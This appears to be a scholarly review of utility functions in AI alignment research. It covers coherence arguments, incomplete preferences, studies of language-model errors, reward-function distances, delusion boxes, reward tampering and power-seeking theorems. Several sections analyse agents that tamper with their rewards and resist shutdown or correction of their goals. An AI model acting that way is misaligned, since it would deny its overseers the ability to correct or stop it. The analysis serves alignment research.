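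An obvious fix is to allow only reasonable utility functions, but it is hard to define "reasonable". One commenter on *What are we assuming about utility functions?* considered three restrictions and rejected them all. Requiring the function to be simple would rule out human values, which are complicated. Requiring it to depend only on the present state of the world would also rule them out, because people care about history and would prevent past suffering if they could. Requiring it to make sense to humans would rule out the values of an octopus, which an AI could work out and pursue.

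Bales is more hopeful, suggesting that researchers could study how current training methods shape an AI's goals, or argue that simple utility functions are more likely because they are easier to compute. A function that gives one point for every chess game won, with no limit on when, where or how many, would give researchers some idea of how an AI would behave. But they would then need to know something about the AI's goals from the start, and the coherence argument was attractive because it seemed to allow predictions without this knowledge. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) likewise concludes that coherence alone is little help in predicting what an advanced AI will pursue.

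The triviality objection matters for trained systems because it means we cannot predict what they will do merely by expecting them to be coherent. It does not affect an agent that plans with a utility function its designers wrote, because that function rules out most behaviour.

### Agents that have no preference between some options

In his interview with MIRI, Hibbard defends studying only utility maximisers partly by saying that an AI with no preference between two outcomes "cannot decide". Critics reply that such an agent can choose any option as long as it does not prefer another one.

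Suppose a delivery robot scores routes on speed and safety but has no rate for trading one for the other. Route P scores 9 for speed and 2 for safety, Q scores 4 and 8, and R scores 3 and 7. The robot never takes R, because Q is both faster and safer. P is faster than Q but less safe, so the robot can choose between them by tossing a coin or by any other rule. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes people as choosing in the same two stages, first ruling out options that another option beats and then picking from the rest, often with some randomness.

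An agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, calls this a preferential gap and gives the example of choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone who was indifferent would choose the egg if it came with an extra dollar, but many people would still have no preference.

No utility function can represent such a gap. If P⁺ is a version of route P with a speed of 10, the robot prefers P⁺ to P but still has no preference between P⁺ and Q. A utility function would need u(P) = u(Q) and u(P⁺) = u(Q), so u(P⁺) would equal u(P). But the robot prefers P⁺ to P, which requires u(P⁺) > u(P).

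There is also a money pump for agents with gaps in their preferences. Suppose an agent starts with the egg and a dollar. It has no preference between these and the album, so it may swap them for the album. It also has no preference between the album and the egg alone, so it may then swap the album for the egg and end up a dollar poorer. But its preferences never force it to make these swaps. Thornley proposes that the agent avoid the loss by never choosing something it likes less than an option it has already turned down. Having given up the egg and the dollar, it would then refuse the egg alone and keep the album. Thornley shows that this rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers and its own later choices. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Petersen (2023) worked out a formal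 version of this reply.

Gustafsson's arguments rely on the principle that only the options an agent can still reach should affect its choice. Thornley's rule violates this principle, because whether the agent accepts the egg depends on what it refused earlier. Whether or not that is a fault in a person's reasoning, an engineer could easily build a machine that records what it has turned down. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness does work as a prediction about AI, but leaves others to argue for this.

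Hibbard's claim that such an agent cannot decide therefore looks wrong. But the agent may still be unsafe or hard to predict. It has reason to avoid cycles, since the example of the three contracts involves only definite preferences. It can also choose something its designer never thought of. For example, a route across a crowded playground that scored 11 for speed and 0 for safety would be unbeaten, because no other route is as fast.

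### Objectives that are uncertain on purpose

Some researchers think designers should deliberately leave gaps in an AI's preferences. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley argues that an AI making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have a utility function in the strict sense.

The argument starts from results in ethics. An AI that maximised total wellbeing would prefer an enormous population with lives barely worth living to a smaller population of very happy people. One that maximised average wellbeing could prefer adding a few people who are horribly tortured to adding many who are slightly less happy than everybody else. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that every complete ranking of populations leads to at least one of six such conclusions. His proof finds a cycle in which one principle requires world 1 to be better than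 world 2, another requires world 2 to be better than world 3, and so on, until the last world has to be better than the first.

Eckersley considers two ways to avoid the cycle. One is for the AI to treat some worlds as impossible to compare. At least two comparisons in the cycle have to stay open, because if world 1 is better than world 2, and world 2 is better than world 3, then world 1 must be better than world 3.

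Alternatively, the AI could be partly confident in each comparison, such as 70 per cent sure that one world is better than another. With a cycle of three worlds, any single ranking can satisfy at most two of the three principles. At least one principle must therefore have at least a one-in-three chance of being violated, no matter how the AI spreads its confidence over the possible rankings. Eckersley proves that for a cycle of n + 1 steps, this minimum is 1/(n + 1).

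An AI with gaps or doubts of this kind needs a rule for acting on them. It could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random, look for a clearly better option or do research to settle the matter. Eckersley finds none of these ideal. One suggestion is to take the action most likely to be best if it leads by a large enough margin, and otherwise to ask for supervision. The choice of rule makes a big difference, because uncertainty alone does not stop an AI from being a maximiser. If it maximises the average of several possible utility functions, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is to be right, it is still maximising a single utility function.

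Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents whose objectives are certain and open-ended will almost always try to disempower others, whereas agents whose objectives are uncertain will try this only against those who threaten a wide range of objectives. Neither conjecture has a proof. Eckersley's argument is also about how people should build AI, and developers may not follow the advice.

### Whether language models fail in consistent ways

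Experiments can test part of the disagreement. A system that competently pursued the wrong goal should go wrong in much the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how far this is true of language models by splitting their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average result and the target. Variance measures how widely the results scatter around their average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared bias of 9 and no variance. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has no bias and a variance of 9. Both models have the same total error. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of this split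 that works with probabilities.

The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about risky traits such as a wish to survive. They generally collected at least 30 samples per question.

The share of error that came from variance grew as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were more erratic.

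The effect of model size was mixed. Among the Qwen3 models, which went up to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones' errors were more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were about as erratic as the smaller models' or more so, though this trend was noisy. In another experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, meaning they learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

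Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like a system steadily pursuing the wrong goal. Several critics think this goes too far. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) objects that a model with almost no error would still count as highly incoherent if its remaining error was variance. RobertM also points out that the small models in the imitation experiment failed because they lacked ability, so their failures don't show what a capable system would aim for. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the scatter behind the main result might come from the questions and not from the models, because a long chain of reasoning can make more of the available answers look plausible than a short one can. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the single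 measure mixes problems with different causes and remedies.

In the discussion under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the "Hot Mess" researchers accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, and they revised their blog post. But one of them defended the main findings that longer tasks reliably made errors more erratic and that larger models were not reliably more consistent. The same researcher argued that a secretly scheming AI would show up as bias, because it would keep producing the same unwanted outcome.

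The study is good evidence against assuming that models become consistent simply by getting larger. It is much weaker evidence about their goals, because it measures errors against a target that the researchers set. A chess program can lose a hundred games in a hundred different ways while trying to win every one. Hägele and colleagues believe that the training objectives for their tasks were broadly correct. Where the objective is wrong, they expect bias to dominate as models improve, which is what people fear from badly chosen utility functions. The models they tested were current in the summer of 2025, and developers have since released far more capable ones.

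### A language model in a maze

A more direct test is to give an agent a goal and see how well that goal predicts its behaviour. Researchers need to choose the goal beforehand because every behaviour fits some utility function. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave the model a full text map of a maze and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The 300 mazes were 7 to 15 squares across and ranged from having no inner walls to being densely walled. The researchers ran the model ten times on each maze and compared its moves with the best possible ones.

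The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3 per cent in the smallest mazes to 78.7 per cent in the largest. It was 100 per cent in mazes without inner walls and 66.6 per cent in the densest ones. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model seems to have responded to the task rather than to accidental features of the layout.

It was less reliable when the maze contained a key:

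| Maze | Runs that reached the goal | Runs that picked up the key |
|---|---|---|
| The key opens a door on the way to the goal | 100% | 100% |
| There is a key but no door | 98.9% | 17.0% |
| Two equally short paths, with a useless key on one | 71.4% | 67.3% |
| The same two paths without a key | 75.5% | n/a |

In the maze with a key but no door, 75 per cent of the model's mistaken moves took it towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. A utility function based only on reaching the goal would predict most of the model's moves but not its tendency to move towards the key.

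The researchers also looked at whether the model's mistakes came from false beliefs. They trained a probe, a small network that reads another model's internal activity, to reconstruct the maze as GPT-OSS-20B represented it. The probe identified about 75 per cent of the squares correctly before the model began to reason. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were optimal in the reconstructed one. Many apparent failures to pursue the goal may therefore have been sensible moves given the model's inaccurate beliefs about the maze. Someone who fitted a utility function to the moves alone could mistake these false beliefs for different preferences.

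The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. The model's moves changed only when the researchers altered its internal activity in every layer at once, so they could not confirm that the map they had decoded was guiding its choices. They also tested just one fairly small model, on short tasks with a goal stated in the prompt. A model could do well on such tasks without having any lasting goals of its own.

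## Comparing utility functions by the behaviour they produce

Predicting everything an agent will do is usually too hard, but predicting what would change if it had a different utility function can be much easier. Researchers keep the environment and the agent's abilities the same, swap one function for another and compare the results, which are sometimes identical.

### Functions that differ only on paper

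Most of the relevant mathematics is about reward functions in a Markov decision process, an environment with a set of states where the chance of moving to each next state depends only on the present state and the agent's action. The function R(s, a, s′) gives the reward for taking action *a* in state *s* and arriving in state *s′*. The agent maximises its total discounted reward, so R serves as a utility function.

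Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the agent's choices unchanged, just as it did for the walker with the umbrella. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, identified another harmless change, potential shaping. The designer chooses a function Φ, the potential, which gives every state a number, and then replaces each reward *r* with

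r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose a robot can reach its destination through a park or along a street. The discount rate γ is 0.9, and the rewards stop when the robot arrives. The designer picks a potential of 4 for the start, 0 for the park, 10 for the street and 0 for the destination.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start to park | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 4 = −4 |
| Park to destination | 10 | 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 10 |
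| Start to street | 5 | 5 + 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 10 |
| Street to destination | 2 | 2 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −8 |

Under the original rewards, the park is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the street 5 + 0.9 × 2 = 6.8. After shaping, the park is worth −4 + 0.9 × 10 = 5 and the street 10 − 0.9 × 8 = 2.8. The park is still better by 2.2, even though the first step towards it now earns much less than the first step towards the street. Both routes lose exactly 4, the potential of the state where they both start. Later states don't change the totals, because the robot loses the potential it gained on entering each one when it leaves.

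Shaping can make an agent learn much faster by giving it hints along the way. Ng and colleagues also proved that any added reward not based on a potential can change the best policy in some environments. Klassen's (2016) slides on their paper include the example of a bicycle-riding agent that went in circles. An agent that gets a bonus for moving closer to its goal, but no penalty for moving away, can collect the bonus on every lap. If the bonus comes from a potential and there is no discounting, the gains and losses over a full lap add up to zero.

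### Measuring how far apart two functions are

Two functions that are not equivalent may still be close enough for one to stand in for the other. A developer could test this by training an agent on a learned reward function and watching what it does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that this test can mislead. Failed training can make a good reward function look bad, and the agent may behave well even when the reward function is wrong. Suppose a user prefers place A to B and B to C, but the learned function ranks A first, then C, then B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's least favourite.

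Comparing the values of two utility functions directly is a poor way to tell whether they produce different behaviour. Multiplying a function by a thousand makes its values very different but changes no choices. If a function's values are all very small, negating it leaves them almost the same but reverses every preference.

Gleave and colleagues therefore proposed a distance called EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first removes any shaping by adding to each reward R(s, a, s′) the average of

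γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)

over random states S and S′ and random actions A. If a designer raises the potential of *s*, the original reward falls, but the average rises by the same amount. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted functions and converts it into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). Equivalent functions are at distance 0 and exact opposites at distance 1.

If the EPIC distance between two functions is small, an agent that follows the best policy for one can lose only a limited amount as measured by the other. This limit holds even in untested environments, as long as the random transitions used to compute the distance cover the ones the agent will make. But some of those random transitions may be impossible, such as a robot jumping from one end of a building to the other. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues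 (2022) object that EPIC therefore evaluates learned functions outside their training data, where their values are inaccurate. Gleave and colleagues include such transitions on purpose, because what is impossible in training may become possible after deployment.

In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) raise a different objection, that EPIC's limit depends on the size of the rewards rather than on the difference between the best and worst results the agent could get. If the rewards are in the thousands but all policies score within one point of each other, a limit of ten points is useless. Their own distances, STARC metrics, avoid this problem by comparing functions within one particular environment.

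A STARC metric first removes differences that cannot affect behaviour. These include shaping and any redistribution of reward among an action's possible outcomes that keeps the average the same. For example, if an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, rewards of 10 and 0 for reaching them are equivalent to a reward of 5 for each. The metric then divides each function by its size, so that scale doesn't matter, and measures the distance between the resulting functions.

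One way to do the first part is to replace each reward with the average of

R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′)

where V(s) is the total discounted reward that some fixed policy can expect from state *s*. For the robot, take the policy that tosses a coin at the start. Under the original rewards, V is 7.9 at the start, 10 in the park and 2 on the street. The step to the park becomes 0 − 7.9 + 9 = 1.1, the step to the street becomes 5 − 7.9 + 1.8 = −1.1, and the final steps become 0. Under the shaped rewards, V is 3.9, 10 and −8, and the results are again 1.1, −1.1 and 0. The two functions are therefore at distance 0.

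In general, Skalse and colleagues proved that a STARC distance is 0 exactly when two functions rank all policies in the same order. They also proved a bound on the value that an agent can lose by pursuing the wrong function. Write J₁(π) for the expected total reward of policy π according to R₁, and suppose R₂ rates π₂ at least as highly as π₁. Then

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

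where d is the distance and U is a constant that does not depend on the two reward functions. Here R₁ could be the true objective and R₂ the proxy. If policies score between 0 and 100 on the true objective, U is 2 and the distance is 0.05, then switching to a policy that the proxy rates at least as highly can cost at most 10 points. The bound covers every such switch, so it applies to an agent that improves only part of the way as well as to a perfect maximiser. But the theorem says only that some U exists, and in a given environment it could be large.

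There is a matching lower bound. For any two functions, some switch that is acceptable under R₂ causes a loss of at least a fixed fraction of the range times the distance. A large distance therefore means that a bad switch exists, though a particular agent may never make it. No distance could give this guarantee for every environment. As Gleave and colleagues note, if the next state is random regardless of what the agent does, all policies do equally well and even opposite functions cause no loss.

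Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments with 32 states and four actions. The correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for Wulfe and colleagues' method, and 0.856 for a STARC metric built in the same way. In a simulated reaching task with continuous movement, they had to estimate the distances from samples. The estimated distances were in the right order, but the estimate for two equivalent functions was about 0.9 when the true distance was 0, so a developer could not safely use a number like that in the bound.

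A more basic obstacle is that the developer can't measure how far the proxy is from the true objective without knowing that objective. Gleave and colleagues accept that developers rarely know it outside benchmarks. They suggest comparing learned functions with one another instead, since functions that several methods agree on are more likely to be right. Even with an exact distance, the developer would learn only how much an agent could lose, not what it would do.

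### Four agents and a box that alters what they see

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) compared what agents with different utility functions would do in the same situation. Their agents are all variants of Hutter's AIXI and choose actions by nearly the same formulas as Hibbard's. Each agent has access to a "delusion box", which can change observations from the environment before they reach the agent. As part of every action, the agent sends the box a program. At first the box passes everything through unchanged.

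| Agent | What gives it utility | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward in its latest observation | Sets the reward to its maximum of 1 for good |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show it has reached its goal | Shows itself those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation correctly | Shows itself a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out possible environments | Does not use the box consistently, because it would learn too little |

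The agent is initially unsure whether the box exists. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and r̄ the average reward it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P, because the box, if it exists, gives a reward of 1 at every step. Not using it is worth at most 1 − P(1 − r̄), even if the agent expects a reward of 1 at every step when there is no box. The reward-seeking agent will therefore use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), which is about 67 per cent if r̄ is 0.5. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough for P to exceed the threshold.

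The goal-seeking agent needs even less evidence that the box exists before it will use it. Its utility halves with each step it takes to reach the goal. If reaching the goal properly would take ten steps, but three observations are enough to show success, the agent will use the box once it thinks there is more than a 1 in 128 chance that the box exists, because 2³⁻¹⁰ = 1/128.

The knowledge-seeking agent gets more utility from observations that it thought unlikely. It wrote the box's program itself, so it cannot learn much about the outside world by watching the output. The agent may well try the box to find out how the box works, but it has no reason to leave it on.

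Ring and Orseau describe these results as arguments rather than full proofs. The comparison also doesn't fully isolate the effect of the utility functions, because the agents weight the future differently. The knowledge-seeking agent, for example, gives weight only to its knowledge at one fixed distance into the future. The weighting makes little difference for the reward-seeking agent, at least, since Ring and Orseau say their argument holds for many other weightings.

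Hibbard compares the box to wireheading, which is named after experiments in which rats neglected to eat so that they could keep activating a wire connected to the pleasure centres of their brains. In the box, the reward-seeking agent only has to overwrite one number, so it can still see everything else, but the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, so they can no longer see the world.

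An agent that can still see may be harmful. Ring and Orseau also considered a world that can rewrite the agent's program, which gives the agent something to lose. In a simplified case, the only alternative program is a "simpleton" that always gets zero reward. The reward-seeking agent's best strategy is then the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to keep its original program. It already gets its reward for as long as it survives, so it only has to work on surviving. Many other utility functions also give an agent reasons to survive.

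Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best suited for general AI, because it alone behaves as its designers intended. This recommendation is weak because most people who build an AI want it to do something other than learn. Also, although the agent stays interested in the real world, its utility function doesn't stop it from running a harmful experiment if the results would be informative.

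Daniel Dewey reached a similar conclusion about reward-seeking agents in the same year. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) reports his argument that such agents will alter their environments to get rewards, whether or not this achieves what their designers wanted. An agent can do this without a delusion box. If its reward comes from a button that its owner presses, it can take control of the button while still seeing its environment accurately. Dewey instead proposed an agent that has a pool of possible utility functions and learns from evidence how much weight to give each one.

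### A utility function defined on the agent's model

Hibbard thought that people avoid deluding themselves because they care about the world as they believe it to be, rather than about what they see. He gave the example of his dogs, who were out of his sight and hearing as he wrote. He believed they were resting in the kitchen, and this belief satisfied his wish for them to be happy. A film about happy dogs would not have satisfied it, because he would have known it was only a film.

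He proposed giving an AI a utility function of this kind. The agent first uses its history of actions and observations to learn a model of its environment, *q*. It then assigns utility to the states of the model. Since it can't be sure which states the environment has passed through, it takes an average:

u(h) = the sum, over all state histories z, of P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

Here P(z | h, q) is the probability of the states *z* given the history *h*, and u_q says how good those states are.

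One of Hibbard's examples works like a coin that someone tosses every fourth step. The agent can see the coin and has to guess which side will be up at the next step. It can always guess right when the coin isn't about to be tossed and is right half the time when it is, so its average score is (3 × 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. The agent also has a delusion box that can show it either side of the coin.

Whether it uses the box depends on what its guess has to match:

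| The agent scores 1 if its guess matches | Average score without the box | Average score with the box always on |
|---|---|---|
| What it sees | 0.875 | 1 |
| The coin itself, according to its model | 0.875 | 0.5 |

An agent that only has to match what it sees can set the box to show heads and guess heads every time. Hibbard's agent knows that the box gives no information about the coin. With the box on, it would soon be guessing at random which side was up, so it leaves the box off. His other example gives the same result for something the agent has to infer because it never sees it directly.

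The agent avoids the box because it scores higher when its estimates are accurate, and it needs to keep observing to make them accurate. Hibbard acknowledges in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* that this reason disappears in a fully predictable environment. Once the agent has learned how such an environment works, it can calculate the state without observing it, so it no longer gains anything by avoiding the box.

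The examples don't contradict Ring and Orseau, whose self-deluding agents have utility functions that depend only on observations. Hibbard's agent also takes its own actions into account, so it can allow for having blinded itself. But Hibbard says these are only examples, and he did not prove that a broad class of agents would behave the same way.

### Whether the agent would change its own function

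An agent that can rewrite its program might get around all this by giving itself an easier utility function. The agent that guesses the coin could switch to a function that always pays 1. Hibbard proved that it will not, under three assumptions:

- The discount rate stays constant.
- The environment cannot read or change the agent's program.
- The agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement.

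The agent judges any change by the utility function it has now. After the switch, it would have no reason to watch the coin, so its guesses would be right only half the time, which is a loss under its present function. More generally, the agent already follows the policy that scores highest on its present function, so switching to another function cannot raise that score.

This proof does not depend on the utility function being about a model. A reward-seeking agent would also keep its function, as would an agent whose designers had got its function wrong. The second assumption is also strong, because real programs run on computers that other people and programs can access. Ring and Orseau's results about survival come from dropping this assumption.

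An agent that doesn't change its own values may still have a reason to change people's values, a flaw Hibbard found in his own 2001 design. In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, he suggests scoring the future by the values people have now, as predicted by the agent's model of them. If the agent changed someone's rating of a future from 0.4 to 0.9, that future would still score 0.4, so the agent would gain nothing. He also averages the ratings only over people alive now, because the agent could otherwise raise the average by creating new people who are easy to please.

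People's values change, so Hibbard wants the agent to keep relearning its model. But an agent that judges everything by its present utility function may have reason to resist an update. Hibbard's later book describes this as an inconsistency between an agent's utility function and the definition it comes from, and suggests avoiding it with agents that model themselves.

### When the description matches nothing

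Designers have to write a model-based utility function before the agent has learned its model, so they can't refer to parts of the model directly. They have to describe what they mean and rely on the agent to find it. Hibbard's first example uses the description "the environment variable that is not observed". This works because there is exactly one such variable. If there were none, or several, the description would not identify what the agent should pursue.

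How serious this is depends on what the designers know about the environment. For chess, they can program in the whole model, so the agent has nothing to discover. If they know nothing about the environment, they can't write a model-based utility function. Hibbard places the physical world between these two cases. A designer might ask for John Smith to be healthy and supply his name, address and photographs. If nothing in the agent's model matches this description, the agent either fails or keeps exploring until something does.

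Hibbard expects that designers can make valid assumptions about the physical world. But he takes for granted that there are algorithms for matching descriptions to a learned model, and the matching may be the hardest part. Arghal and colleagues could only partly recover a small maze from a language model's internal activity, and a person's health is much harder to identify than a maze wall. If a description matched the wrong thing, the agent would pursue it, which could do more damage than if the description matched nothing. Yudkowsky's objection about tiny smiling faces could also apply here, if the agent's category for people included crude imitations of them.

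The model also has to be accurate. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) points out that an agent with a bad model will have much simpler problems than self-delusion. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves trying to dry their hair.

### Reading incentives from a diagram

Hibbard's examples required a full description of the environment, including its probabilities. Researchers can sometimes get the same answer from a diagram of what affects what. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) use squares for an agent's decisions, diamonds for its utilities, and other nodes for everything else that can vary. A solid arrow means one thing affects another, and a dotted arrow into a decision means the agent has that information when it decides.

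One of their diagrams shows an agent that can tamper with its own reward function. Reduced to a single decision, it has these parts:

- S₁ and S₂ are the states of the world before and after the agent acts.
- A₁ is the agent's action.
- Θ₁ and Θ₂ are the settings of the reward function before and after the action.
- R₂ is the reward the agent then receives.

The action affects the next state, so there is an arrow from A₁ to S₂. Some physical system has to compute the reward, and the agent may be able to interfere with that system's settings, so there is also an arrow from A₁ to Θ₂. The reward depends on the current state and settings, so there are arrows from S₂ and Θ₂ to R₂.

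An agent can gain by controlling something only if a path of arrows leads from its decision, through that thing, to its utility. This diagram has two such paths:

A₁ → S₂ → R₂

A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂

The agent can get more reward by improving the state of the world, which is what the designer wants, or by changing the reward function, which is wireheading.

Everitt and colleagues then change the objective. The agent now predicts the states that each policy would lead to and scores them with its current reward function. In the diagram, the arrow into R₂ now comes from Θ₁ instead of Θ₂. The action can still change Θ₂, but Θ₂ no longer affects the reward, so the agent has nothing to gain from tampering. Everitt and colleagues cite Hibbard's 2012 paper as one source of this solution, and his idea of judging the future by people's present values works in much the same way.

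Adding another step to the diagram can bring back an incentive. If the agent's next action, A₂, depends on the settings it has by then, there is a new path:

A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃

The present reward function still determines R₃, so the agent will want its later self to keep that function. This agrees with Hibbard's result about self-modification. It also means the agent could have a reason to stop its designers from correcting the function, even though the agent has no reason to corrupt it.

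The same method works for systems that only answer questions. Suppose a system predicts share prices and is rewarded for being right. If traders act on its predictions, those predictions can affect the reward by moving the market. The system could predict that a company's shares will be worthless in a week and be right because the prediction ruined the company. One remedy is to reward the system for matching what would have happened if nobody had read its prediction. The real market then no longer affects the reward, so the system has no incentive to influence it.

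These diagrams need no numbers, so they are easy to apply to systems that nobody has built. But they can't show how strong an incentive is, or whether the agent is capable enough to act on it. They also depend on having the right arrows. Someone who forgot that the agent could change its reward function would leave out the arrow from A₁ to Θ₂, and the diagram would show no danger.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the utility in the diagram is partly a fiction for a trained system, which usually runs a fixed policy and receives no rewards after training. They treat the system as if it were still pursuing the reward from training, because they think this predicts its behaviour well. Sometimes the prediction is wrong, as with the agent that Shah and colleagues trained, which kept collecting shields even when no path led from them to its reward.

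## What most utility functions lead to

A designer may not know which utility function an AI will end up with, but Omohundro argued in 2008 that most of the possible ones would lead to similar behaviour. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in 2012. Their claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that agents with very different final goals will share many instrumental goals, which they pursue because these help with almost anything else. Bostrom's list includes survival, keeping the same final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. For example, an AI that makes paperclips can make more of them, and an AI that plays chess can play more games, if it stays switched on and has more computing power.

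Hibbard repeats Bostrom's example of an AI that aims only to compute pi and might wipe out humanity to remove a threat to itself and get more computing resources. Hibbard takes the risk seriously but objects to Omohundro's phrase "basic AI drives" and to Bostrom's "instrumental goals". In his framework an agent has only a utility function, a model of its environment and a rule for picking actions, so he prefers the term "unintended instrumental actions". A drive sounds like a second motive that could compete with the utility function, but Hibbard's agent takes people's computers only if this raises its expected utility.

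He adds that a utility function that increases with human health and well-being will not motivate any action that reduces them. This isn't quite right, because such a function could favour an action that harms some people but helps others more. But he is right that the outcome depends on the function, so the thesis must be about how many functions would favour taking the computers.

*Instrumental Divergence* (Gallow 2024) points out that Bostrom's statement of the thesis also combines two claims. The first is that most agents would find things like resources and survival useful if they had them. The second is that most agents are likely to pursue them, and only this claim predicts what an AI will do. Gallow, for example, would find a billion dollars useful but is not at all likely to try to become a billionaire, because it would take too much time and might well fail.

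### A fork with four end states

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) prove a theorem about what agents would do in Markov decision processes with finitely many states, each with its own reward. They fix the environment, vary the rewards, and ask how many reward functions make a given action optimal.

In the simplest case, a robot stands at a fork. The left path leads to end state A, and the right path leads to a junction where the robot can choose end state B, C or D. It stays for ever in whichever end state it enters and maximises its long-run average reward, so the rewards along the way make no difference. If we draw every reward independently from the same continuous distribution, each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward. Three of the four are on the right, so going right is optimal with probability 3/4. If the junction led to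 99 end states, the probability would be 99 per cent.

This only works if the robot is far-sighted. If it considered only the next reward, it would compare A with the junction, and the probability of going right would be 1/2.

The theorem doesn't need independent rewards. If a reward function makes the left path better, such as 10 for A, 7 for B, 4 for C and 1 for D, swapping the rewards of A and B makes the right path better. This works for every reward function that favours the left, and different functions remain different after the swap. So among all the ways of arranging a given list of rewards, at least as many favour the right as the left. In this example, the 10 is at A in six of the 24 arrangements and on the right in the other 18.

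In larger environments, Turner and colleagues compare the futures open to the agent after one action with those open after another. If the first set contains a copy of the second once some states swap labels, the first action is optimal for at least as many arrangements as the second. This also requires some further conditions on which states each action can reach. The same result holds for probability distributions over reward functions, so it covers cases where nobody is sure which function the agent will have.

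"Most" here means most arrangements of one list of rewards, with each arrangement given the same weight, although Turner and colleagues note that some may be likelier than others in practice. Arrangements that produce ties are left out of the count. If the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, the robot strictly prefers the right path only when the 0 is at A. In the other three arrangements, both paths lead to a reward of 1, so it has no reason to prefer either. The right path still counts as preferred in most cases, because one arrangement favors it and none favors the other path.

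### What "power" means in the theorem

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent can do from there, averaged over reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the total discounted reward of the best policy starting in *s*. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in *s* already, because the agent has no control over it. The fraction at the front turns the total into an amount per step. If rewards are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, A has a power of 1/2, because the robot is stuck with whatever A pays. The junction has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws. (It equals the probability of going right only because the rewards are uniform.)

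At the fork, the path with more power is also more often optimal, but this isn't true everywhere. Turner and colleagues describe an environment where one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the second action is optimal with probability 2/3. Power is an average, so a large advantage under a few reward functions can outweigh a small disadvantage under most of them.

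Shutdown in these models is usually like A, a single state with no way out. In the video game Pac-Man, running into a ghost ends the game, while other moves leave thousands of possible end states open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most are nothing like the game's own score. Keeping options open is not always bad for people. The same reasoning suggests that a robot in a room with a vase will tend not to break it straight away, because this would rule out every future with an intact vase.

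Turner and colleagues conclude that far-sighted agents would generally stop us from switching them off if they could. They also conjecture that such agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. They say their results do not prove that superintelligent AI will seek power, because real agents rarely see their whole environment and learned policies are rarely optimal.

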